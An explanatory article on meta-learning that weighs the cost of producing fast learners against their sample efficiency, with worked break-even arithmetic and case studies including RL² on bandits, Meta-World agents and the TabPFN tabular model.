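# How costly training can produce agents that learn quickly: sample efficiency and the data cost of making a learner

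## The cost of making a learner and the examples it then needs

Meta-learning, or "learning to learn", is a branch of machine learning in which a slow training process, run over many problems, produces a system that can learn a new problem from little data. The amount of experience used to build such a system is very different from the amount the finished system needs to learn something new. Arguments about whether AI systems learn efficiently often go wrong because one side means the first amount and the other means the second.

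*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a system for which we know, at least roughly, both how much experience training took and how much the trained agent needs on a new task. The Adaptive Agent is a neural network that solves small puzzles in a simulated three-dimensional world. It sees through a first-person camera and has a goal, but it may not know all the rules. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both vanish and new objects appear, and the agent has to discover this by trying. Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 steps, where a step is one observation and one action. In training the agent had at most six trials on a puzzle, which is at most 1,800 steps, or four minutes. On puzzles from the same simulated world that the team had kept out of training, the agent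 adapted within minutes, about as fast as practised human players.

Training the Adaptive Agent took at least four billion steps, more than two million times 1,800 steps. At the same pace, that would be about seventeen years of continuous play. This count excludes the earlier training of a smaller "teacher" network that guided the agent during these steps. The agent is sample-efficient on a new puzzle, but far from it when its whole training history is counted.

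*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) defines sample efficiency as the amount of data a learning system needs to reach a chosen level of performance. This is a good definition, but to apply it to the Adaptive Agent, we must first decide when to start counting data.

### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from reward. It observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, then receives a new state and a number, the reward. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a racing game. The state is the picture of the track plus the car's speed, the actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and the reward is one at the finish line and zero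 everywhere else. Later rewards count for slightly less, so finishing sooner is worth more.

If the track's slipperiness varies from race to race, each degree of slipperiness is a separate task. The task distribution is the set of these tasks, together with how often each one occurs. What a driver learns about how to steer and when to brake carries over to other races, but the driver has to find out how slippery the track is during each race.

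The outer loop is the slow process that works on the first kind of knowledge. It may be gradient training (many small corrections to a network's weights), evolution or some other search. Running it over many tasks to produce a better learner is called meta-training. The result is the inner learner, which adapts to one new task at a time. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy, while meta-reinforcement learning learns the algorithm that turns experience into a policy.

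An inner learner can keep its weights fixed and learn from examples in its input or memory, which is called in-context learning. The Adaptive Agent does this. Its memory persists from one trial to the next, and the system clears it when the task changes. An inner learner can also change its weights, sometimes using a learned update rule, meaning one that an outer loop found rather than one written by a person. Either way, it starts with a prior, which is the set of assumptions it makes about a task before seeing any examples.

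A held-out task is a task the makers kept out of training. It may come from the same distribution as the training tasks, like a degree of slipperiness that happened not to come up, or from outside it, like a boat race. Production cost is all the data, interaction and compute used before the learner meets its first new task. Amortisation means spreading that one-time cost over all the tasks people later use the learner for.

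### Four quantities

Even when the two loops are considered separately, "cost" and "efficiency" can each mean more than one thing. Making a learner takes outer data, the experience or examples used in the outer loop, and outer compute, the computation that loop requires. The two usually rise together, and people easily confuse them when the data come from a simulator.

OpenAI's robot hand shows why outer compute and real-world data need separate entries. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports about 13,000 years of simulated experience for the network that moves the fingers. The training ran for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 further machines with 32 processor cores each. A second network, which worked out the cube's position from camera images, trained without real photographs. The engineers used measurements from the physical robot to set the simulator's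 starting point, and they tested on the real hand. But the 13,000 years of experience used machine time and electricity, and no observation of the real world. The same is true of any synthetic data that a program generates.

The 13,000 years also span successive versions of the system. Over those months the engineers kept changing the simulator, the algorithm and even the network's architecture, and they carried the training progress over from version to version. Production cost as defined above includes the training of all these versions. A figure for the final run alone would be smaller, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what it takes to get such a learner for the first time.

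The third quantity is the number of examples the finished learner needs on a new task. Hoppmann and Scholz warn against confusing it with adaptation speed, the rate of improvement per round of training. A learner that goes over the same ten examples a thousand times needs many rounds of training but only ten examples. Beck and colleagues distinguish applications in which every trial counts from the start from those in which the agent may first explore for some trials without its reward counting. The count of examples should include these free trials, because they are also experience on the new task.

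The last factor is the distance between the new task and the training tasks. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual protocol draws the training tasks from a fixed distribution and assumes that the test tasks follow roughly the same one. A learning speed measured this way depends on both the learner and the distribution. Hoppmann and Scholz would want every measurement repeated for tasks from outside that distribution. The distance has no standard unit, and Beck and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include some measure of how similar two tasks are.

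The robot-hand project compared two policies that received nearly the same amount of training but on different tasks. Engineers trained each for just under 14 days on a simpler job, turning a block to a series of target positions. The settings were the same except for the range of simulated conditions, which the engineers chose by hand for one policy and an algorithm widened automatically for the other as it improved. On the physical hand, the first policy reached an average of 2.7 targets in a row and the second reached 13.3. The exact ratio means little with ten trials per policy, and the experiment measured how well the skill transferred to the robot, not how fast the policy learned there. But the gap is too wide to attribute to chance, and it could not have been predicted from the amount of training.

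### Slow learning as the source of fast learning

The phrase "learning to learn" comes from psychology. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. He used each pair for six rounds, sometimes swapping left and right, then replaced it with a new pair. After many pairs, the monkeys needed only one round to work out which object to choose in the other five, whether or not their first choice had food under it. They had learned how this kind of problem works, so with each new pair they only had to find out which object had the food.

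Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1980s. In his 1987 diploma thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed programs that improve how they learn, and in 1998 Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt edited *Learning to Learn*, a book of such work. Interest grew strongly again once neural networks were large enough to train on thousands of tasks.

From about 2013, deep reinforcement learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on reward, produced systems that matched or beat people at video games and then at board games. But these systems needed many orders of magnitude more practice than a human expert, and critics concluded that people could not learn this way. Botvinick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, replied in a 2019 review that traces the slowness to two causes. First, gradient training has to change the weights in small steps, because large ones overwrite what the network learned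 before. Second, a generic network has a weak prior, meaning it can fit almost any pattern and so needs a lot of data to rule out the wrong ones. A learner with a stronger prior considers fewer hypotheses and finds the right one faster, provided it is among them.

The review then describes a remedy for each cause. An agent can get around the small steps by storing past situations and their outcomes, then looking up the most similar ones when it meets a new situation. This works immediately, but only if the agent judges similarity well, which it learns to do through slow gradient training. An outer loop can get around the weak prior by training a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) on many related tasks, until the network's own activity does the learning on each new one. This training is also slow and has to come first. The review concludes that "where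 fast learning occurs, it necessarily relies on slow learning".

Two techniques are not enough to establish that fast learning necessarily depends on slow learning, and the review by Botvinick and colleagues mentions a case that is hard to fit to this claim. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition, have a useful built-in assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Engineers put that assumption there by hand, without an outer loop to train it. Botvinick and colleagues attribute such built-in assumptions in animals to evolution, which they treat as the slowest learning process. For machines, one would have to count the engineers' years of trial and error as slow learning too. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute. It is safer to claim only that a fast learner has a strong prior that fits its tasks, and that producing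 this prior took earlier work or learning.

### What the speed costs

Beck and colleagues describe two drawbacks of meta-training. It needs significantly more data than ordinary training, because it has to produce a whole learning algorithm rather than a single skill. The algorithm is also fitted to the tasks it was trained on, so it may do worse on others.

One example is a robot cook that has to find its way around each buyer's kitchen. If it learned from scratch there, it would take too long and break too many plates. So the maker first trains it in many kitchens, which is expensive but only has to happen once. The robot then needs only a short look around the buyer's kitchen, provided that kitchen resembles the ones it trained in.

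The second cost has a clearer example, in which an agent has to find a hidden goal that always lies somewhere on a semicircle. After meta-training, the agent walks along the arc until it hits the goal. If the goal is instead on a semicircle with a larger radius, this strategy is no longer ideal, though it probably still beats searching from scratch. If the semicircle faces the other way, the agent searches where the goal can't be, and the prior that used to speed it up makes it slower than a learner with no prior.

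### When production pays for itself

The first cost can be set against the savings with a little arithmetic. Let C be the production cost, s the cost of learning one task from scratch, and f the cost of learning one task with the finished learner, all in steps and all for the same level of performance. Over n tasks, starting from scratch each time costs n × s. Making the learner and then using it costs C + n × f. The two are equal when

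n = C / (s − f)

and from there on every further task saves s − f steps.

If producing a learner takes 1,000,000,000 steps, and each task takes 1,000,000 steps from scratch but 1,000 with the finished learner, the learner saves 999,000 steps per task and breaks even after about 1,001 tasks. Including production, the average is 101,000 steps per task after 10,000 tasks and 2,000 after a million. These are round numbers, but plausible ones. Beck and colleagues say that training a robot by reinforcement learning typically takes millions of steps, and the Adaptive Agent's figures are of the same order as those used here for production and for the finished learner.

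Making the finished learner ten times faster still, at 100 steps per task, lowers the break-even point only from 1,001 tasks to 1,000. Once f is small next to s, the break-even point depends almost entirely on how much data was used to produce the learner and how hard the tasks were to begin with. If f is as large as s, the learner never makes up for the data used to produce it.

The formula holds only if every task comes from the distribution the learner trained on. Suppose one task in ten comes from outside it, and the wrong prior doubles the number of steps needed to learn each of those tasks to 2,000,000. The average f rises to 200,900 and the break-even count to about 1,250. If half the tasks are like that, the learner saves no steps on average, so no number of tasks will make up for the billion steps used to train it.

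It also treats all steps as equally expensive, which is clearly wrong for a robot. If a simulated step costs a thousandth as much as a real one, a billion simulated steps cost as much as a million real ones, and making the learner has recovered its cost by the second task. This is why most robotics work of this kind trains in simulation. Beck and colleagues likewise recommend meta-training where data are cheap to collect beforehand or where learning during deployment is prohibitively expensive.

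Basing s on learning from scratch also favors meta-training more than any other comparison would. A developer without a meta-trained learner would more likely take a network already trained on many tasks and continue training it on the new one. Beck and colleagues cite a test on varied visual tasks, such as Atari games, in which meta-reinforcement learning did no better than this simpler method. Where the simpler method takes no more training to produce and learns the new task as quickly, meta-training has no advantage, whatever its break-even count against learning from scratch.

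## A recurrent network trained on families of small problems

In November 2016 two groups published nearly the same way of using slow reinforcement learning to produce a fast learner. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, noted that the best Atari system of the time needed nearly 40 days of play to master one game, while the human player in the same study had practised for two hours. They attributed the gap largely to the system's lack of a good prior, and set out to train one into a network. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, did the same at DeepMind with a slightly different network and training algorithm. Most of the problems were tiny, and mathematicians had already worked out very good strategies for some of them, so what the outer loop produces can be checked against those strategies.

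### How the training works

Both groups used a recurrent network, whose internal activity serves as its memory. The weights determine how the memory changes and which action follows. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task from the task distribution, for instance a slot machine with unknown payout rates.
2. Clear the network's memory.
3. Let the network act. At each step it receives the current state, its own last action and the reward that action earned. RL² adds a signal that marks the end of an attempt, or episode.
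4. If the task allows several episodes, keep the memory from one episode to the next.
5. When the task is over, change the weights slightly in the direction that increases the total reward over the whole task. Then draw a new task.

In practice, the algorithm uses a large batch of experience for each weight update. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and nothing in it refers to learning how to learn.

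The network becomes a learner because of how the tasks vary. Suppose the left arm pays better on half of the slot machines and the right arm on the other half. The same weights have to work for both kinds of machine, so always pulling left, or following any other fixed habit, earns no more on average than pulling at random. The network can tell the machines apart only by what has happened since its memory was last cleared, so the changes that increase average reward are the ones that make its choices depend on past rewards. Because reward counts over the whole task, training also favours useful exploration, such as an early pull that earns little but reveals the better arm.

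After training, the researchers freeze the weights. Write W for the weights, h for the memory and x for the input, which includes the last action and its reward. At step t the network computes

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t); W)

and picks its action from h(t). W no longer changes, but h does, and every reward feeds into it. A run of losses on one arm alters the memory until the network switches to the other arm. This is a second learning algorithm, with no gradient steps in it, and it runs entirely in the network's activity. Wang and colleagues tested how much it relies on reward by removing the reward from the input and leaving everything else in place. Performance fell to chance on all the slot-machine tasks.

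### Comparison with strategies designed by people

The slot-machine problem is known as the multi-armed bandit. Each arm has its own fixed probability of paying 1, which the player doesn't know, and otherwise pays 0. The player has a limited number of pulls. Staying with the arm that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while trying the others uses up pulls.

The two groups compared their networks with three well-known strategies. The Gittins index, published in 1979, gives each arm a score that combines its expected payout with the value of what further pulls would reveal. UCB (upper confidence bound) takes each arm's average payout and adds a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. Thompson sampling uses the results so far to draw a plausible payout rate for each arm, then pulls the arm with the highest drawn rate.

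Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed machines, with 100 pulls on each, or two million pulls in all. The arms' payout rates were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. On 300 new machines from the same distribution, the frozen network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB but more than the Gittins index. This result averages the best five of 100 random combinations of training settings. The team chose those five on half of the test machines and scored them on the other half, so the score is fair. But the training total should include the rejected runs, which brings it to 200 million pulls if all 100 ran to the end.

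Duan and colleagues varied the number of arms and pulls, and tested on 1,000 new machines for each combination. The average total rewards for five of their nine combinations were:

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Gittins | Thompson | UCB | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
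| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

RL² sometimes beats the Gittins index, which Wang and colleagues call optimal for games of a fixed length. This is possible because the optimality theorem covers a slightly different problem. The index maximises total discounted reward, where later payouts count for less (Dhankhar, Mishra and Bodas, 2024, *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index*), so another strategy can do slightly better in a game that stops after exactly 100 pulls. Duan and colleagues also had to use approximations of the index.

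With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² achieved only 88% of the Gittins index's advantage over random play. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, and it then did as well as that strategy. So the network could represent a better algorithm, but the outer loop had failed to find it. They saw a similar pattern on small random worlds with ten states and five actions. With ten episodes per world, RL² earned 156 against 150 for the best hand-designed method, but with 100 episodes it earned 1,914 against 1,974. The outer loop's learning problem appears to get harder as tasks get longer.

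Training for the bandits took up to 1,000 rounds with a batch size of 250,000. If the batch size counts single pulls, as is usual for this algorithm, training used up to 250 million simulated pulls to produce a learner that plays games of 10 to 500 pulls. On this problem, the learner approximates the Gittins index, a formula from 1979 that requires no training data.

Meta-training is more useful for problems that nobody has a formula for solving. Wang and colleagues linked the two arms so that if one gives a reward with probability p, the other does so with probability 1 − p. A loss on one arm is then evidence in favour of the other. Standard strategies don't use this evidence, but networks trained on linked arms did, and they clearly outperformed a network trained on independent arms.

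In another game, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. With five pulls available, the trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, although this gave 0.85 less on average than trying one of the ten, and then took 5 on each of the remaining pulls. Thompson sampling, even with the correct prior, searched through the ten arms one by one.

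### Why the result approximates Bayesian inference

Let p(k) be the frequency of task k in the task distribution and P(h | k) the probability of seeing the history h on that task. Over the whole of training, the same history h will come up on many different tasks. The share of those occasions that belong to task k is

p(k | h) = p(k) × P(h | k) / Σ p(j) × P(h | j)

where the sum runs over all tasks j. This is Bayes' rule, although nobody programmed it. It is simply the proportion in which different tasks produce the same history. After the same history, the network has the same memory and so responds in the same way. The response that earns the most on average is the best one for that mixture of tasks. A perfectly trained network therefore behaves as if it had started with the task distribution as its prior and updated it correctly after each observation.

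*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy if the outer loop has converged to its optimum. This is a strong condition, and the outer loop did not meet it in the game with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

A simple example with coins shows what the prior does. Every coin in training lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, half of the coins being of each kind, and the learner has to predict the next toss. After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads is

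(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A learner with a uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, predicts heads with probability (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.67. It needs four heads in a row to get above 0.82, which the trained learner reaches after one.

Now suppose someone hands the trained learner a fair coin. Let d be the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. The prediction for heads is

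(0.9 × 9^d + 0.1) / (9^d + 1)

which gives 0.50 at d = 0, 0.82 at d = 1, 0.89 at d = 2 and almost 0.90 from there on. When tails are ahead, the same values apply to tails. With a fair coin, d drifts up and down at random, so the prediction keeps swinging between confidence in heads and confidence in tails. After 100 tosses there is only an 8% chance that d is exactly zero. In all other cases the learner gives one side a probability of at least 0.89. The learner with the uniform prior is by then usually within 0.1 of the correct answer.

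More tosses do not help, because the trained learner's prior gives a fair coin a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise it. While the learner predicts 0.9 for one side, its average log loss (a standard penalty for confident mistakes) is 1.74 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for always answering "fifty-fifty". The learner needed only one toss in the first case because training had narrowed its prior to two coins.

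These numbers describe an ideal Bayesian learner. A real network trained on such coins would almost never have seen a sequence with 50 heads and 50 tails, so its training would not determine what it does there. It could do better or worse than the formula.

In an experiment close to this example, Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked arms that paid with probability 0.9 and 0.1, then tested them on independent arms. The networks did worse there than a network trained on independent arms. But they did well on linked arms with any other payout rates, even 0.6 and 0.4, although their prior was wrong about those too. This is probably because the player only has to pick the better arm, and on linked arms the one with the better record is the right guess whatever the exact rates are, so the wrong prior doesn't change the decision. With independent arms, both may be good, and wins on one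 give no information about the other, so a wrong prior can lead the player to pick the worse arm.

### How the inner learner differs from the outer loop

A meta-trained network also learns in a different order from the gradient training that produced it. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared the two on problems for which earlier researchers had described how ordinary networks learn. In the simplest problem, the learner must find the matrix that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Such a matrix is a sum of patterns, each with its own strength. Gradient training on a single matrix learns the stronger patterns first, and the time each pattern takes is inversely proportional to its strength.

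Rabinowitz then meta-trained a recurrent network on many such problems. Each problem had a new random matrix, and at every step the network received a new input and the correct output for the previous one. The trained network learned almost all the patterns at the same time. The same contrast appeared on curved functions and on bandits in which a cue indicates which arm is good.

One would expect this from Bayesian inference. In the smallest version, with two inputs, two outputs and very little noise, two examples are generally enough to determine the whole matrix, so an efficient learner need not leave the weak pattern for later. Someone who stops an ordinary network's training early can expect it to have the main structure but lack the details, whereas a meta-trained network interrupted partway through a task will make different kinds of errors. The "strongest first" order comes from the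 learner's prior and is not a general law of neural networks.

The difference can go further than the order of learning. Model-free reinforcement learning algorithms repeat whatever was followed by reward, while model-based ones use knowledge of what leads to what. Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train their network on a task from neuroscience. Each of two actions leads to its own room three-quarters of the time and to the other action's room otherwise. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. If an action leads to the less likely room and the player finds a reward there, a model-free learner repeats the action. A model-based learner switches, because the other action leads to that room more often. The trained network switched. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other explanations, so it suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

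Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) offer a harder test in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. In their tasks, five variables influence one another through hidden links of strength −1, 0 or +1, and one variable is always invisible. The agent first has four steps to collect information, in some versions by setting variables itself. Then the environment forces one variable to −5, and the agent tries to pick the variable with the highest value, which it receives as its reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the forced variable earns 0. To average more than 0, the agent must know what the forced variable affects.

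Correlations are not enough for this. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, age influences both exercise and heart health, so the two can be correlated even if exercise has no effect on the heart. In one of their test cases, a trained agent picked the right variable where the best strategy based on correlations alone picked the wrong one. Across the experiments, agents with frozen weights drew causal conclusions from observations, chose informative interventions and answered questions about what would have happened under a different intervention. The outer loop was model-free and contained no notion of cause and effect.

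There are 59,049 possible link patterns. The researchers held out 408 of them for testing and excluded relabelled copies of those patterns from training, which rules out memorisation. The test patterns still came from the same generator as the training patterns. The results show that the agent's choices depend on causal structure, but because they measure only behaviour, they don't show how the network computes those choices.

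### From pictures to robot arms

The method also works when the input is an image. Wang and colleagues recreated Harlow's monkey experiment on a simulated screen, using photographs in place of objects. Tested on 1,000 photographs it had not seen in training, the network always chose the rewarded one from the second round on. But only 43% of the training runs with the best settings produced a network this good. A 94% chance of getting at least one would require five runs, and all five would count towards the training needed to produce it.

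Duan and colleagues trained RL² on 1,000 small mazes that the agent saw through a camera, with two episodes in each. On 1,000 new mazes of the same size, the average successful path fell from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second, because the agent usually remembered where the target was. The second path was no longer than the first in 92% of these mazes. Learning became less reliable with even modest changes from the training conditions. In larger mazes, which the agent had never trained on, the average successful path fell from 180 steps to 152, and the second path was no longer than the first in 71% of mazes. When the agent had a third episode in a large maze, which it had never had in training, the average went back up to 169. These figures come from the best training run, and the runs differed greatly.

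Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, tests agents on new goals for a familiar skill, which come from the training distribution, and on new skills, which come from outside it. Each skill, such as pushing an object, is a family of tasks that differ in the positions of the object and the goal. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard tests. In ML1, an agent trains on one family and is tested on new goals within it. In ML10 and ML45, it trains on 10 and 45 families respectively and is tested on five held-out ones.

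*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaBFM, an agent that combines meta-training on rewards with a component that learns, without any rewards, to pursue many possible objectives. MetaBFM reached near-perfect success on six ML1 tasks. It did about as well as standard meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training families of ML45, but it failed on the five held-out families.

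*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. Its agent receives the same inputs as RL², but its memory is a small network that updates its own weights by gradient steps while the robot acts. The agent also stores a summary of each past episode. It succeeded more than 50% of the time on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45, beating other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. RL² did much worse on those families, and METTA was also ahead on the training families.

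The two studies had very different setups, so they do not directly contradict each other. Grigsby and colleagues used a faster version of the simulator, started from demonstrations and trained on two episodes per task. Najar and colleagues trained from scratch on five episodes per task and allowed 25 in the test. They also gave all methods the same limited amount of training, so some of the weaker methods might have caught up with more training.

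It is not clear what produces METTA's success on new families. Najar and colleagues credit the self-updating memory, but switching the updates off barely changed the results on ML10. Their explanation is that the robot can see the goal's position in ML10, so it only has to recognise the task family, which is easy. On a version of ML1 with a hidden goal, the robot succeeded far more often in the first episode with the updates than without them, and without them it was still behind after 25 episodes. The fast learning therefore shows most clearly when the skill is known but the goal is not, while something else in the system accounts for most of the gain on unknown skills.

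Grigsby and colleagues also tested whether agents could adapt to a new goal. They trained agents to walk forward with thousands of different simulated bodies, then rewarded them for walking backward or crouching. Agents trained with standard meta-reinforcement learning failed to adapt to the new reward. The reward-free component of MetaBFM adapted and kept improving well past the two episodes it had trained on, but it was noticeably weaker at walking forward.

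A navigation task gave a similar result. The agents had trained on goals in three quarters of the map. When the goal lay in the remaining quarter, MetaBFM adapted but needed more than 20 episodes to reach its best performance. Grigsby and colleagues write that training on a set of rewards pushes an agent towards "a narrow prior" over rewards. As with the coins, a learner that allows for more possibilities takes longer to settle on one.

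### Meta-training against ordinary training plus fine-tuning

If a new family lies outside the prior anyway, meta-training may not be necessary. The simpler alternative is to train a network on all the available tasks in the ordinary way and then fine-tune it, which means continuing to train its weights on the new task. Mandi and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found in 2022 that this did no worse than meta-reinforcement learning. At the time, the result was a serious argument against meta-training for anything beyond variants of known tasks.

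METTA's success rate of over 50% on new families is well above RL²'s under the same conditions, so the 2022 result no longer describes the best that meta-training can do. But METTA's result does not settle how meta-training compares with ordinary training on all tasks followed by fine-tuning, because Najar and colleagues compared METTA only with seven meta-reinforcement learning methods.

A fair test would give both approaches the same training experience and then the same number of steps on the new family. METTA's 25 test episodes of 500 steps come to 12,500 steps. Training a robot from scratch typically takes millions, so a fine-tuned network could match METTA only if its earlier training helped a great deal. It might well do so, because METTA hardly benefits from its memory updates on ML10. Much of METTA's success there could come simply from having practised ten related skills, and ordinary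 training on those skills would provide the same practice.

The case for meta-training is stronger when the skill is familiar and the robot must find one hidden fact, such as the goal's location. In the hidden-goal version of ML1, METTA's self-updating memory made a large difference within a single 500-step episode, which is very little data for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

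## TabPFN, a network that learns small tables after training on synthetic ones

Many people need to predict one column of a table from the others. A hospital, for example, may have a table of past patients with columns for age, blood values and whether the disease returned, and want to predict that last column for new patients. Most such tables are small. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public collection, have fewer than 10,000 rows. For about twenty years, the best tools for these predictions were gradient-boosted trees. Programs such as CatBoost and XGBoost build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and start from scratch on every new table.

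TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network) starts with a prior learned in an outer loop. Hollmann and colleagues trained it on about 130 million synthetic tables and no real ones. The first version, from 2023, handled up to 1,000 rows. The 2025 version handles up to 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes, the possible values of the label it predicts.

### How the training works

The outer loop repeats these steps:

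1. Draw the general settings of a table, such as its size and how complicated its relationships are.
2. Draw a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow means that one quantity influences another.
3. Give each arrow a random function. It may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
4. For each row, feed random numbers into the points that no arrow leads to, and pass the values along the arrows with some noise added.
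5. Pick some points as columns and one as the label. The other points influence the table but don't appear in it.
6. Make the table messier by distorting some columns, rounding others and deleting cells.
7. Hide the labels of 128 rows, let the network predict them from the rest of the table, and change its weights slightly to make the true labels more probable.

The network is a transformer, a design that can process each part of the input using information from the other parts. It processes every cell using the other cells in its row and then those in its column. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards and consisted of about two million weight updates, each using 64 tables. At roughly 1,100 rows per table, the network trained on more than 140 billion rows.

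The hospital uses TabPFN by giving it the table of past patients together with the new patients' rows. One pass through the network produces a probability for each possible label, without changing the weights. This is in-context learning, as in the recurrent networks, except that all the examples are in the input at once. TabPFN also works on bigger tables than the outer loop produced for training, which had at most 2,048 labelled rows and 160 columns.

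### Why the predictions approximate Bayesian ones

Let D be the labelled rows, x a row with a hidden label, y the true label and q(y | x, D) the probability the network gives to it. Training minimises the average of

−log q(y | x, D)

over all the tables that the generator can produce. Suppose that whenever the generator produces a particular D and x, the label turns out to be "yes" in 70% of cases. If the network answers 0.7, its average loss is 0.88 bits. If it answers 0.9, the loss is 1.10 bits, because the confident mistakes cost more than the confident successes save. In general, the average loss for a given D and x is

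H(p) + KL(p, q)

where p is the true distribution of the label. The first term is the uncertainty that no learner can remove. The second measures how far q is from p, and it is zero only when they are equal.

That true distribution is the Bayesian posterior predictive

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where φ stands for a causal graph with all its functions. It averages the predictions of every mechanism the generator might have used, weighted by how well each fits the labelled rows. The reason is the same as for the slot machines, where the mixture of tasks behind a given history followed Bayes' rule. Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic generator, as *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes, but training needs only samples from the generator. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes the result as amortised Bayesian inference, with only a single pass for each new table.

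The predictions can still be wrong for two reasons. The network may approximate p poorly, which more training can fix. Or p may be wrong for the hospital's table because the generator rarely or never produces tables like it, just as the learner trained only on biased coins had trouble with a fair one. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) treats this second problem separately, as "prior error". Training for longer on the same generator doesn't reduce it, and a larger table may not either. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 theoretical result that the symmetries built into such networks do not by themselves guarantee convergence to the right answer on arbitrary new tasks.

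### The developers' results

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets within its size limits. On the 29 with categories as labels, it took 2.8 seconds on average and did better than every conventional method they tried, even when those methods had four hours to tune their settings. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and rescaled it so that the best method on each dataset scored 1 and the worst 0. When both were tuned, TabPFN averaged 0.952 and CatBoost 0.822. On the 28 datasets with numerical labels, the corresponding scores for prediction error were 0.968 and 0.875. The rescaling makes averages across datasets possible but hides the size of the differences, since the best method gets 1 and the worst 0 even if all the methods are within 0.02 of one another.

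In a direct test of sample efficiency, TabPFN did as well with half of the training rows as default CatBoost did with all of them. Training on 130 million synthetic tables therefore produced a learner that needs about half as many examples as a good hand-designed one. A factor of two is modest, but CatBoost is a much stronger comparison than learning from scratch.

Even if TabPFN saved 5,000 rows on each table, it would have to be used on nearly 30 million tables to make up for the artificial rows it was trained on. But an artificial row takes almost no effort to generate, while a row about a patient may take years to collect. In machine time, the two weeks of training come to 336 hours and each table saves up to four hours of tuning, so training breaks even after about 84 tables. The true figure is higher, because the developers trained a separate network for numerical labels and ran many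 smaller trainings to choose the settings. It is still very small compared with the software's more than three million downloads, a count from *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, the company that now develops TabPFN.

TabPFN learned quickly, but it was at first slow to make predictions. For a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, the 2025 version took 0.2 seconds to predict a single new row, while a trained CatBoost model took 0.0002 seconds. TabPFN can avoid much of this delay by storing its internal state for the labelled rows and reusing it.

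### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found a smaller advantage for TabPFN, or none. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5, a successor from late 2025, with twelve conventional models on twelve medical yes-or-no predictions. TabPFN beat the best conventional model on two and lost on ten. Most differences in ROC AUC were within 0.02, and TabPFN's median running time was 5.5 times as long. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since TabPFN had to beat whichever of the twelve models scored highest on each task, and one dataset had 139,528 patients, more than this version supports. Still, a hospital that already uses boosted trees would have gained little by switching to TabPFN.

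Shaktah and colleagues also count 21 earlier clinical comparisons. TabPFN won seven, conventional methods won seven, and in the other seven the winner depended on the task. Many of these studies used private data and prepared it in different ways, so some of the disagreement may come from the data rather than the models.

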